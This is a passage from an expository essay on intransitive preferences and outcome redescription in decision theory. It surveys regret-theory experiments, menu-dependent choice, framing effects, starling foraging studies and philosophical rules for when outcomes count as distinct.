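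Loomes and Sugden concluded instead that rationality doesn't require transitivity. They presented regret theory as an alternative theory of rational choice, in which a reasonable person's preference for A may depend on what he would have to give up for it. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), they extended the theory to choices among more than two options and argued that, in this version, a person with cyclic pairwise preferences would neither go round forever nor lose all his money to a dealer. Someone who treats these cases as Broome treated Maurice would say instead that the chooser never violated transitivity, because the A he accepted and the A he refused were different things.

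Both sides agree about what the man picks, what he feels and whether he is being sensible. They disagree about whether transitivity applies to gambles alone or to gambles together with their rejected alternatives. The redescriber applies it to the latter, and transitivity then rules out fewer patterns of choice. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, complain that such redescriptions often save an axiom only trivially, and the recipe above is an example. It would accommodate a cycle in the opposite direction just as easily, given a Ψ that gives small gaps more than proportional weight.

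Regret aversion makes the theory falsifiable because, for suitably arranged gambles, it permits a cycle of preferences in one direction and rules out the reverse.

### Cycles in the predicted direction

Loomes and colleagues tested that prediction on 200 people. They were following up on preference reversal, an older finding that people put a higher price on a long shot than on a safer bet but take the safer bet when they have to choose between them. Regret theory can explain this as a cycle involving the two bets and a sum of money. Other economists had blamed the procedures used to obtain the prices, so Loomes and colleagues didn't ask for prices and only had people choose between two options at a time.

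One of their ten sets of gambles was this:

| Gamble | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | £10 | £3 | £3 |
| Middle bet | £7.50 | £7.50 | £1 |
| Sure thing | £5 | £5 | £5 |

With squared gaps, a person prefers the middle bet to the long shot (by 2.4), the sure thing to the middle bet (by 0.4) and the long shot to the sure thing (by 7.6). For the reverse cycle, he would have to prefer the long shot to the middle bet, the middle bet to the sure thing, and the sure thing to the long shot. In the 40% state, the long shot beats the middle bet by £2.50 and the middle bet beats the sure thing by £2.50, but the sure thing loses to the long shot by £5. Under regret aversion that one large gap outweighs the two small ones, so the three comparisons add up to less than zero. The same is true in the other two states, for the same reason. The three comparisons therefore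 have a negative sum overall and can't all be positive, so no version of the theory with regret aversion allows the reverse cycle.

Loomes and colleagues asked each person 20 questions, 15 of which came from five sets of gambles. For four of the sets, all three choices were on the same sheet and people could go back and change their answers, which made it hard to cycle by accident. At the end, each person rolled a twenty-sided die to pick a question, then opened a sealed envelope containing a numbered ticket that determined what their chosen gamble paid.

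On the gambles in the table, 28 of 100 people chose in the predicted cycle and one chose in the reverse cycle. The predicted cycle was more common than the reverse in all ten sets, and significantly so in seven. Of the 200 people, 98 cycled only in the predicted direction, 19 only in the reverse direction, 11 in both, and 72 in neither. If the two directions were equally likely, a split as uneven as 98 to 19 would occur less than once in ten trillion experiments.

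But occasional slips can also make one cycle far more common than its reverse, as with the man who errs one time in ten. Each person answered each question only once, so the experiment couldn't measure how often people slip. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, reanalyzed another of the ten sets, in which 23 of 100 people had shown the predicted cycle and none the reverse. They could reproduce the results exactly by assuming that 23% of people had cyclic preferences and nobody made mistakes, and almost as well by assuming that nobody had cyclic preferences and that people erred on 1%, 9% and 31% of answers to the three pairs. An error rate of 31% is high for people who could check their work, but the data don't rule it out.

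### Splitting one event into two

The layout of the questions was also a problem. Comparing the long shot with the middle bet takes three columns, because the prizes change twice, but the middle bet and the sure thing need only two, because the middle bet pays £7.50 across the first 70%. The experimenters merged columns where neither bet's prize changed, so the middle bet appeared with two £7.50 prizes in one question and a single £7.50 prize in another.

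Chris Starmer and Sugden had reported an event-splitting effect in 1993, in which people give a prize more weight when its chance is split into two events than when it is shown as one. Birnbaum and Schmidt showed that this effect could produce the whole cycle in a model that values each gamble separately but is sensitive to how many branches it has. They took the model's settings from earlier experiments.

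| Question as laid out | Value of first gamble | Value of second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot or middle bet, three columns | 4.33 | 5.33 |
| Middle bet or sure thing, two columns | 3.79 | 5.00 |
| Sure thing or long shot, two columns | 5.00 | 5.01 |

The middle bet's value drops from 5.33 to 3.79 when its two £7.50 prizes are merged into one, and the long shot's rises from 4.33 to 5.01 when its two £3 prizes are merged. Choosing the option with the higher value in each row produces the cycle that regret theory predicted, although the model never compares a prize with the one forgone. The two values in the last row are nearly equal, so with these settings the model only weakly explains why anyone would choose the long shot over the sure thing.

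Starmer and Sugden recognised the problem, and in 1998 they ran the choices again, controlling for event splitting. Birnbaum and Schmidt then repeated the choices with every gamble in three-branch form and asked each question twice. The table gives the results for the set of gambles described above. Prizes in the last two studies were in dollars.

| Study | People | Predicted cycle | Reverse cycle | Predicted cycle both times |
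|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loomes and colleagues, 1991 | 100 | 28% | 1% | asked once |
| Starmer and Sugden, 1998 | 90 | 19% | 7% | asked once |
| Birnbaum and Schmidt, California | 313 | 8% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Birnbaum and Schmidt, Hannover | 103 | 6% | 7% | 3% |

The predicted cycle's lead over its reverse fell from 27 percentage points to 12 when event splitting was controlled. The comparison is rough because the participants were different, but it suggests that the layout produced about half the original effect. In the two later studies, the lead almost disappeared. When participants answered a second time, the reverse cycle was slightly more common than the predicted one in California, and the two were equally common in Hannover. Birnbaum and Schmidt used repeated answers to measure error and estimated that about 7% of the Hannover students truly held cyclic preferences, counting both directions.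 They couldn't reject the hypothesis that all the California participants were transitive.

However, Birnbaum and Schmidt's studies gave participants less opportunity to regret their choices. In the 1991 experiment, every participant played one question for real. In California, only ten of 314 did, and in Hannover the students received a flat five euros whatever they chose, so they had no real outcome to regret. This may account for some of the difference, although people can also imagine regret over a hypothetical bet.

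### Gambles built for each person

Another possible reason for finding few cycles is that people differ. Gambles that would produce a cycle in one person may fall outside the range that would produce one in another. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2013), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, therefore took measurements from each of 54 students in Rotterdam and used them to design that student's gambles.

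For each student, the experimenters first found six prizes that were equally spaced in value to that student. The lowest was €20. The computer offered a choice between a one-third chance of some larger sum (otherwise €11) and a one-third chance of €20 (otherwise €16), and adjusted the larger sum until the student was indifferent. That sum became the second prize, and the computer repeated the procedure with it in place of €20 to find the third, and so on. On average, the six prizes were about €20, €33, €45, €60, €75 and €90.

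A second round of questions measured how quickly the weight students gave a gap grew with its size. For 35 students the weight grew more than proportionally, as regret aversion requires, and for 15 it grew less than proportionally. For the group as a whole, a two-rung gap weighed about 3.2 times as much as a one-rung gap.

The third round presented 14 sets of three gambles assembled from the student's own ladder. Many of the sets had the same structure as A, B and C above. In one set, the first gamble was two rungs better than the second in one state and one rung worse in each of the other two, and the same was true of the second against the third and the third against the first. Anyone who gives a two-rung gap more than twice the weight of a one-rung gap should choose in a cycle.

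Depending on the set, between 6% and 19% of students chose in a cycle in either direction, whereas coin-flipping would produce 25%. About as many students cycled only in the predicted direction (15) as only in the opposite direction (12). Of the ten students whose weighting departed most clearly from proportion, none produced more than three of the 14 cycles the theory predicted.

Carelessness can't explain such a low number. When the same question came up twice in the third round, students gave the same answer 73% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 16% per answer. A student with a true cycle would get all three choices right about 59% of the time, so should have shown roughly eight cycles in 14 sets.

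Baillon and colleagues fitted regret theory and prospect theory to each student's answers in the second round. Regret theory predicted 49.6% of the choices in the third round, no better than chance. Prospect theory, in which a person values each gamble separately but distorts the probabilities, predicted 55.9%, which was modestly but significantly better than chance. The apparent extra weight on large gaps may therefore have been distorted probability, in which case there was no reason to expect cycles.

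The test also has weaknesses. The measuring questions used gambles with two prizes, while the final questions used gambles with three, which are harder to compare, and an error in an early measurement carries into later ones. Among those ten students, cycles did become more frequent as the weighting became more extreme, as regret theory predicts. Cycles were also more likely the more a student exaggerated the larger of two differences, a measure taken from a rival theory that is based on perceived similarity and does not involve regret.

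None of this makes every cycle an error. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) had 22 people make each choice 60 times and found that seven of them held cyclic preferences at least part of the time. But the gambles came from an earlier study designed to detect people who pick whichever gamble is more likely to pay more, regardless of how much more. A reanalysis of that study had found that about 11% of preference patterns cycled in the direction this rule predicts and 18% in the opposite direction. A single feeling that everyone weighed in the same way would not explain both.

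### Regret without the cycle

People can report regret, so cyclic choices aren't the only evidence of it. If they were, adding "having forgone 1" to an outcome would merely restate the choices. In *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret* (2004), Camille and colleagues asked people to choose between two wheels of fortune and then rate their feelings about the result. Participants sometimes saw only their own wheel's result and sometimes saw both. When healthy participants saw both, their feelings about a given prize depended on what the rejected wheel would have paid, and they learned to make choices that avoided regret. A small group of patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes, were pleased to win and unhappy to lose, but the rejected wheel's result had little effect on their ratings or later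 choices.

Two people can therefore receive the same prize and know the same facts about the prize they missed, yet differ in whether they feel regret. This supports counting regret as part of the outcome for the healthy participants but not for the patients. The support is limited because there were few patients and damage to this region affects more than regret, but it doesn't depend on anyone's choices forming a cycle.

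Feedback offers another way to study regret. In *Regret theory and risk attitudes*, Somasundaram and Diecidue (2017) found that regret aversion predominated among their participants and that feedback changed how they treated both risk and regret. But they did not find the risk attitudes that regret theory predicts.

Experimenters can detect regret without looking for cycles, but they haven't established that it causes the cycles people attribute to it. To test this directly, they could tell someone in advance that if he takes the sure £5 over the long shot, he will never see the ticket, so he need not fear finding out that he missed £10. If regret draws him to the long shot, he should now be more willing to take the £5, and his cycle should turn into a ranking with the sure thing first, the middle bet second and the long shot last. If he still cycles with the ticket hidden, "having forgone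 £10" only describes the pattern in his choices and doesn't explain it.

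## Menus, reasons and wording as part of the outcome

Regret theory counts the prize the rejected option would have paid as part of the outcome. Rejected options can also make an act polite or greedy, and the chooser can learn something from them. In either case, he may choose differently when the available options change, even though he still cares about the same things.

A choice between two options is menu-dependent if it changes with the other options on offer. Anyone who has a preference cycle and must pick from all the options in it is menu-dependent, because whichever option they take, they pass over one that they would choose if only those two were available. But a person can be menu-dependent without having a cycle.

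### A slice of cake and a cup of tea

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Two of his examples, which Baccelli and Mongin analyse in detail, show why.

In one example, a guest offered small, medium and large slices of cake takes the medium one. When only the small and medium slices are on offer, she takes the small one. This violates the contraction property, under which someone who picks an option from a set must also pick it from any smaller set that contains it. Baccelli and Mongin point out that this property is more basic than transitivity. Choices that violate it can't all come from one fixed way of comparing options in pairs, whether or not that way is transitive.

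To be polite, the guest takes the second-largest slice, and which slice that is depends on what else is on the plate. Between any two slices she takes the smaller, so her choices from pairs rank small over medium over large, without a cycle. That ranking implies she would take the small slice from the full plate, but she takes the medium one.

In the other example, a woman chooses to have tea at an acquaintance's home rather than not go. If he also offers cocaine, she stays away. Adding cocaine to the menu reverses her choice between tea and not going, even though she never wanted the cocaine.

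The guest learns nothing new about the medium slice when the large one disappears. It tastes the same, but taking it would now be greedy. The woman, by contrast, learns something about her host. Ordinary expected utility theory can handle her case. Suppose tea with a harmless acquaintance is worth 10 to her, tea with a cocaine user is worth −20, and not going is worth 0. If p is the probability that he uses cocaine, going is worth

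10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p,

so she goes when p is below one-third. Before the offer she might have put p at 10%, which makes going worth 7. After the offer p is close to 1, and she stays at home. Her values haven't changed, and neither has the way she weighs them.

An observer could tell the two kinds of case apart by giving the chooser the information without changing the menu. If a friend tells the woman about the cocaine beforehand, she should turn down an invitation that mentions only tea. But no information about the large slice would make it polite to take the medium slice when that is the largest on the plate.

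Both cases can be redescribed so that the guest chooses between "the largest slice" and "the second-largest slice", and the woman between not going and "tea where cocaine is also on offer". Baccelli and Mongin object that the contraction property then holds only because the menus no longer have the relevant options in common. The guest's redescription can still be tested, though. If the host adds a fourth slice bigger than the rest, the guest should move up to the slice that was previously too large for her.

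### Which properties a person cares about

Once manners can be part of an outcome, we need an account of which features count. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, propose that a person sees each option as a bundle of properties but considers only the "motivationally salient" ones. In their theory, a salience function gives the properties he cares about in each context, and a fundamental preference compares bundles of those properties. He picks the option whose salient properties make up the bundle he likes best.

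Some properties belong to the option itself, such as being a big banana, and some to the context, such as the presence of chocolate in the basket. Others depend on both, such as being the last banana left, which would make it rude to take. Dietrich and List illustrate this with four people choosing fruit. Bonnie always takes the largest. Pauline politely avoids taking the last fruit of its kind and otherwise takes the largest she can. Coco doesn't care which fruit he gets unless he smells chocolate, which makes him hungry for the largest. William chooses like Pauline unless he smells chocolate, in which case he chooses like Bonnie.

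| Person | Two small apples and a big banana | The same, plus a small chocolate-covered pear |
|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | Banana | Banana |
| Pauline | A small apple | A small apple |
| Coco | Any of them | Banana |
| William | A small apple | Banana |

Pauline cares about size and politeness in every context, but whether a fruit is polite to take depends on the basket. What Coco cares about changes with the context. Dietrich and List think that sophisticated behaviour, such as following social norms, often fits Pauline's pattern, while framing effects and other limits on rationality often fit Coco's.

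The same distinction separates two of the cyclic choosers from earlier sections. Maurice resembles Pauline because he always cares about cowardice, but staying home is cowardly in only one of his choices. A student who follows Tversky's threshold rule resembles Coco because he considers the odds in some pairs of gambles and ignores them in others.

Choices alone may not reveal which kind of person we are observing. For example, someone may always pick the option most like some reference point, such as his previous choice. He may care about similarity to the reference point itself, or the reference point may alter which features he notices without his knowing. Both explanations fit the same choices, so Dietrich and List suggest using verbal reports, physiological responses and the simplicity of each explanation to decide between them.

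### What the theory forbids

The theory doesn't rule out any choice until the researcher lists the properties that might matter. Suppose the list for the fruit basket contains only size, politeness and whether there is chocolate. The theory then implies that two small apples from the same basket are equally acceptable to Pauline. If she insists on the red one and refuses the green one, the explanation fails.

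She must also choose the same bundle from any two baskets that offer the same bundles. If she takes a small apple from a basket of two small apples and a big banana, she must take a small banana from a basket of two small bananas and a big apple, because both baskets offer a choice between "small and polite" and "big".

The last condition is that she must be willing to choose an available bundle again if she has at some time chosen it in the presence of each of the other bundles now on offer. Suppose that, when offered pairs, she takes bundle S over T, T over U, and U over S. If she then picks S from all three, she has chosen S with U available, so she must be willing to take S when only S and U are on offer. But she takes only U from that pair. The theory therefore forbids this combination of choices, provided the contexts are alike in every listed context property.

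Dietrich and List don't require the fundamental preference to be transitive, so their theory allows the three pairwise choices on their own. Someone might therefore have good, stable reasons for each choice and still have cyclic preferences over bundles of reasons. A reason-based explanation supports the "finer outcomes" reading of a cycle only if preferences over these bundles form a ranking.

The theory becomes empty if the list of properties is long enough, because including properties such as "being the medium slice on a plate of three" lets it explain any choices. Dietrich and List reply that ordinary choice theory has the same weakness, since a theorist can also fit any choices by treating the same slice on different plates as different options. They want to include only properties that could plausibly make a psychological difference, which excludes, for example, whether a yoghurt label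 has an odd number of letters.

### Cycles from learning

Sen's tea drinker learned something from an option she didn't want, but people can also learn from the options they do want, especially when they don't know what counts as a good score. *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) reviews several experiments on this.

In one of them, participants set salaries for two programmers. One had a grade average of 3.8 and had written 10 programs in a fictitious language, and the other had an average of 3.1 and had written 70. The candidate with better grades got higher offers when each participant saw only one candidate, but the one with more experience got higher offers when participants saw both. Sher and McKenzie (2014) also asked participants what they thought low, average and high experience would be among the applicants, and the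 estimates depended heavily on which candidates they had seen. The experimenters then gave those estimates to other people, each of whom evaluated only one candidate. The same reversal appeared, so what people had inferred about the applicants was enough to produce it.

Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie showed in 2015 that the same kind of learning can produce a cycle. They described three sound systems on invented scales, where higher numbers were better.

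| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic range | 10 | 26 | 16 |
| Sound depth | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Acoustic power | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Someone who sees only A and B can tell that a sound depth of 17 is better than 12, but not whether 17 is good. A beats B on depth and power, so if the three scales matter about equally, he should take A. B beats C on range and power, and C beats A on range and depth. He therefore takes A over B, B over C, and C over A.

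He can have a transitive ranking each time. For example, suppose that on each of the three scales he treats the midpoint of the two values in front of him as average and half the gap between them as one point, then adds up the points. This scoring rule is only an illustration, but it gives the same three rankings as the analysis by Müller-Trede and colleagues.

| Pair he sees | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Implied ranking |
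|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | −1 | 3.7 | C, A, B |
| B and C | 3.1 | 1 | −1 | A, B, C |
| A and C | −1 | 2.1 | 1 | B, C, A |

These are the same three rankings the university teacher had on her three days, but his depend on which pair he is offered, not on the day. He therefore always chooses the same option from a given pair, and his sum for the triangle inequality is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, twice the limit.

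The explanation requires him to forget, because if he remembered all three systems, he would have one estimate of each scale and one ranking. Müller-Trede and colleagues ran two experiments in which people made the choices repeatedly. About a third of participants significantly violated the triangle inequality when choosing among these systems. In a second task, where some values were missing, more than half showed significant violations of the kind the analysis predicted. Both proportions are far higher than Regenwetter and colleagues found with gambles.

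The person's beliefs about system A change with the pair it appears in, but the system stays the same, so these cycles don't require finer outcomes. They are also neither noise nor a sign of cyclic preferences. But choices from this table can't show that people really draw these inferences, because someone who just picks the system that wins on two of the three scales would choose in the same cycle. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by telling people the typical range of each scale in advance. People who draw inferences from the pair would no longer need to, so their cycle should weaken, while people who only count wins would go on cycling.

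The explanation also can't cover every cycle. Tversky's students already knew what a dollar was worth and that $5.00 was more than $4.75, so they didn't need to learn this from a second gamble.

### Six hundred lives, described twice

A 1981 study by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman became the standard example of a framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read the programmes' results in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of deaths.

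| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme | Chose the certain programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | One-third chance that 600 people will be saved, two-thirds chance that nobody will be | 72% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die | One-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that 600 people will die | 22% |

Both versions offer the same two programmes, since saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die. Each person saw only one version, but if the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have chosen differently under the other wording.

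Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost makes less difference than the one before. Suppose that saving n lives has a value of √n and losing n lives has a value of −√n. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the certain programme looks better. When the same programmes are described as losses, 400 certain deaths count as −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts as −16.3, so the gamble looks better.

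They regarded the reversal as an error because nothing about the disease, the programmes or the victims had changed. In 1986 they concluded that no theory could be both a good standard of rationality and an accurate description of how people choose, because an accurate theory has to allow framing effects, which in their view are irrational.

The reversal is a cycle with two options. The person prefers "200 saved" to the gamble, and the gamble to "400 dead". A redescriber could remove the cycle by counting "200 saved" and "400 dead" as different outcomes. Dietrich and List's formal definition of a property allows this, since "80% fat-free" and "20% fat" can be different properties even though they apply to the same foods. But Dietrich and List use this to represent what a person responds to, and don't argue that the person is right to respond to it.

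But the two descriptions might not have meant the same thing to participants. In 2014 David Mandel argued that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". On that reading, the two certain programmes are different, because one has at least 200 survivors and the other at least 400 deaths. The framing effect disappeared in his experiments when he made clear that the numbers were exact. However, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson had reported in 2013 that the effect persisted when they added the word "exactly", so this reading probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

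### What a listener learns from the wording

A listener can learn something from which of two logically equivalent descriptions a speaker chooses. McKenzie and colleagues describe a four-ounce container filled to the two-ounce line. People are more likely to call it half empty if it used to be full than if it used to be empty. Likewise, people are more likely to describe a new medical treatment by its survival rate if more patients survive with it than with the old one. Hearing "90% survive" therefore gives a patient more reason to think the treatment is better than the alternatives than hearing "10% die" does.

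In 2017, Leong and colleagues tested whether such inferences cause framing effects. They described a basketball player by the percentage of shots he made or the percentage he missed. People who read about shots made thought that the average player made fewer, so this one seemed better by comparison. The experimenters then gave these estimates to other people, along with a neutral description of the player. Those people rated him more highly when the estimate came from someone who had read about shots made. Blocking the inference also weakened the framing effect.

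This defence treats wording, like the offer of cocaine, as evidence about the outcome rather than part of it. It therefore fails where the listener already has the information. A patient who knows that 85% of people survive the standard treatment should react the same way to "80% survive" and "20% die". The evidence for this defence is also strongest for descriptions of a single feature, such as a survival rate. In the disease problem, the same wording applies to both programmes, so it is less clear what a person could learn from it that would favour one of them.

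José Luis Bermúdez went further in *Frame It Again* (2020), arguing that a person can rationally value the same thing differently under two descriptions even while knowing that both are true of it. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before the goddess Artemis will let his fleet sail for Troy. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and his people, but he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

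Bermúdez's defence is that each description brings out real reasons that the other leaves in the background. Agamemnon has duties as a commander and as a father, and someone who saw the act in only one way would understand his situation less well. A neutral description, such as "causing Iphigenia's death", might bring out neither set of reasons.

But Maurice's two ways of being at home can occur separately, whereas Agamemnon can't obey Artemis without killing Iphigenia. Splitting the act into two outcomes gives him one preference for going ahead and another for refusing, and he still has to do one or the other. Having reasons on both sides may show only that he hasn't yet decided how they compare. He can consider each description in turn and then form a preference about the act as a whole. Bermúdez is persuasive about how a person should deliberate, but less persuasive about whether both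 preferences should remain afterwards.

### Hungry starlings

Manners, reasons and descriptions are harder to measure than hunger, which can also produce a cycle of preferences without irrationality. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) imagine a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her preferences form a cycle because her state changes between the choices.

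Experimenters can overlook such changes in animals. Unlike a person, who can read a description of the options, an animal has to learn about them by trying them, and if the options are food, what it eats while learning affects how hungry it is when it chooses. Several studies had reported that birds changed their preference between two foods when the experimenter added a worse third one, known as a decoy. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspected that the decoy had changed how well fed the birds were.

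Starlings chose between a larger amount of food after a longer delay and a smaller amount after a shorter delay. Both options had the same ratio of food to delay, and each of two decoys had half that ratio. But the birds also waited 60 seconds between feeding opportunities, and with that time included, one decoy provided food at a higher rate than the other. Birds trained with that decoy therefore ate more overall.

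The experimenters first left out the decoys and gave the birds extra food to imitate the difference in intake. The birds preferred the larger, later meal more strongly when they had eaten less, so hunger alone could shift their preference.

The experimenters then tested the decoys with two groups of six starlings. In one group, the decoys affected how much the birds ate. These birds again tended to prefer the larger meal more strongly in the low-intake condition, although the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The gap between the two conditions grew during a session, as expected if accumulated food caused it. In the other group, extra feeding made up for the difference between the decoys, and the experimenters detected no change in preference (p = 0.68).

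They also tested regularity, the principle that adding an option should never make an existing one more popular. The first group appeared to violate it when the experimenters compared two-option choices in one feeding condition with three-option choices in the other. They found no violation when they compared choices within the same condition, where the birds had eaten equally well whether or not the decoy was present.

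The experimenters produced the effect with food alone and found no sign of it when they equalised the food. This is good support for redescribing the outcomes as "the larger meal when hungry" and "the larger meal when well fed", because the experimenters could manipulate hunger separately from the choices they wanted to explain.

However, the groups were small, and failing to detect an effect in six birds doesn't show that there was none. The experiment also tested decoy effects, not cycles. Schuck-Paim and colleagues show how hunger might explain other inconsistencies in animal choice, though they don't claim it explains all of them. In one earlier study, grey jays that had collected about 25 raisins were more willing to go deep into a tube for a larger reward than jays that had collected about 62. The original researchers attributed this to the options the birds had seen before, but the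 birds with fewer raisins may have needed food more.

Other odd preferences in starlings have a different source. *Irrational choice and the value of information* reports that starlings favoured an option that signalled in advance whether food was coming, a preference the study treats as irrational. The birds understood the odds. Given a direct choice between signals, they chose the most promising one over a signal for a 50% chance of food in 83% to 89% of cases. The study's explanation for the preference for advance information is that the birds value information for what it would let them do in the wild. That explains the preference, but it doesn't make the choice a good one in the laboratory.

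## Rules for when two outcomes count as different

Schuck-Paim and colleagues could test whether a meal eaten hungry and the same meal eaten well fed were different outcomes, because they could change how much their starlings ate. Decision theory doesn't require such a test before a theorist splits one outcome into two. Without some restriction, a theorist can remove any preference cycle by redescribing the outcomes. Philosophers have therefore looked for an individuation rule, which is a rule for when a theorist may count two outcomes as different.

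### Turning any cycle into a ranking

Label every outcome with the option the person refused. If he chooses between A and B, the two possible outcomes are "A, having refused B" and "B, having refused A". Give an outcome the number 1 if he does in fact choose it and 0 if he doesn't. The cycle A over B, B over C, C over A then looks like this:

| Pair | Outcome worth 1 | Outcome worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
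| A and B | A, having refused B | B, having refused A |
| B and C | B, having refused C | C, having refused B |
| C and A | C, having refused A | A, having refused C |

In every pair he takes the outcome with the higher number, so he maximises utility. The same would be true if he had chosen the other outcome in any pair.

The proof works for any number of options because each labelled outcome belongs to only one pair. Five options give ten pairs and 20 labelled outcomes, two for each pair. Transitivity constrains "A over B" and "B over C" only because B appears in both, and after the labelling no outcome appears in more than one choice. For larger menus, the label can list everything the person turned down.

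David Hume held that no preference is irrational in itself, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome distinguished extreme Humeans, who accept only this claim, from moderate Humeans, who add that some combinations of preferences are irrational. A cycle is the standard example of such a combination. But if relabelling the outcomes can remove every cycle, transitivity rules out no preferences, and the moderate position becomes the extreme one. Broome concluded that a Humean must either accept this or admit that some preferences are irrational on their own.

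### Herb's car shares

Filipović tests the proposed rules on an investor called Herb, whose only objective is a high return. Herb likes the idea of buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Renault but hates it when the alternative is Volkswagen. He also hates the idea of buying Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault. He therefore prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat.

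Splitting Fiat in two lets Herb rank "Fiat, having refused Renault" first, then Renault, then Volkswagen, then "Fiat, having refused Volkswagen". Broome's repair for Maurice has the same form. But Maurice's reasons make some sense, while Herb's preferences seem merely cyclical. A good rule should exclude Herb's split and might admit Maurice's.

If Herb wants only a high return, his outcomes are sums of money. His choices would then require Fiat's expected return to exceed Renault's, Renault's to exceed Volkswagen's, and Volkswagen's to exceed Fiat's. No three numbers can satisfy all three conditions, so as long as his forecasts stay the same from one offer to the next, he is incoherent under any of the rules below. The case is hard if Herb also sincerely minds which shares he sees side by side.

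### Broome's rule: split only where a preference is rational

Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier, and a fact can be a justifier if it changes how good the outcome is. His second version lets the theorist split outcomes freely but requires the chooser to be indifferent between them unless a justifier separates them. Under both versions, Herb must value Fiat shares equally whatever he turned down for them, so his preferences still form a cycle. Maurice may split "home" in two if staying there really would be cowardly.

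The rule excludes Herb because nothing about the shares has changed, which is the reason most people would give. But it is difficult to say which facts are justifiers. Filipović removes cowardice from Maurice's story. If Maurice stays at home, he will watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after refusing to climb one, but not after refusing Rome. If feeling silly is a justifier, Broome needs to explain why Herb's hatred isn't, since both are unpleasant feelings that a particular alternative causes. If it isn't, Maurice could reasonably ask why he should ignore something that matters to him. Filipović thinks Broome would need a list of permitted feelings, and that we can't draw one up without first deciding which preferences are rational.

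Baccelli and Mongin discuss the philosopher James Dreier's objection that a theorist may find a good reason for someone's choices that isn't that person's own reason. Suppose Maurice had never thought about cowardice and had just failed to notice that his preferences formed a cycle. Broome's rule would still allow staying home to be split into two outcomes, because the difference between them would still justify a preference.

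The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a different complaint in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*. He imagines someone who prefers one outcome to another although rationality requires indifference. She would choose it when offered both, and would pay to get it. Under Broome's rule her utility function can't reflect this preference, so she violates expected utility theory by acting on it. Schwarz thinks it more accurate to say that her desire is irrational and that her choice serves it perfectly well. That seems right for Herb too, if he minds the pairings. His desire is odd, and Broome's rule treats this as a fault in how his preferences fit together.

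### Dreier's rule: ask about choices nobody could offer

In 1996 Dreier proposed that two outcomes are different only if the chooser actually has a preference between them. That preference can be "non-practical", meaning that nobody could offer the two outcomes together, as with the mountains and "home, having refused Rome". Maurice can still imagine staying at home without the cowardice and ask himself whether he would like that better than climbing.

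These imaginary choices give transitivity something to forbid. Maurice's four outcomes make six pairs, of which he can face three in practice. His choices in those three require him to prefer

- "home, having refused Rome" to the mountains,
- Rome to "home, having refused the mountains", and
- "home, having refused Rome" to "home, having refused the mountains".

If Maurice disagrees with any of these, his preferences are intransitive even on the fine description. Dreier would also call him irrational if he didn't care what he had refused, or had never noticed the cycle.

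Herb, however, can pass the test. He prefers Fiat beside Renault to Volkswagen and to Fiat beside Volkswagen, and he prefers Renault to Fiat beside Volkswagen. Filipović objects that Herb's three actual choices are still circular despite these extra preferences, and that we could supply similar preferences for any cycle. But not everyone who could have the required preferences has them. Dreier's rule can identify people who haven't thought about what they are doing, but not people with strange, settled concerns.

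Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, argues that the test can also fail a reasonable person. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, Rome to the mountains because she loves the city, and home to Rome because being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She would still prefer skiing to home without cowardice, so she fails the test that Maurice passed.

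The obvious reply is that we split the wrong outcome. Mauricette passes if we instead split Rome into "Rome, having refused the mountains" and "Rome, having refused home". Mamou accepts that Dreier could test every possible split, but thinks this asks too much of the chooser. The number of questions does grow quickly. Three options produce six labelled outcomes and 15 pairs, 12 of them imaginary, while five produce 20 labelled outcomes and 190 pairs, 180 of them imaginary. The experimenter could begin with the reason the chooser gives and ask only about the split it suggests.

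### Pettit and Mamou: what the chooser cares about

In 1991, Philip Pettit proposed that two outcomes count as different when they differ in a property that the chooser desires or wants to avoid. According to Mamou, Pettit thought that people want things because of their properties, which decision theory leaves out when it includes only attitudes to whole prospects. For example, if John wants to go to the cinema but knows that this would disappoint his mother, the outing has one property he likes and another he dislikes. The theorist finds the relevant properties by looking at how people ordinarily use beliefs and desires to explain each other's actions.

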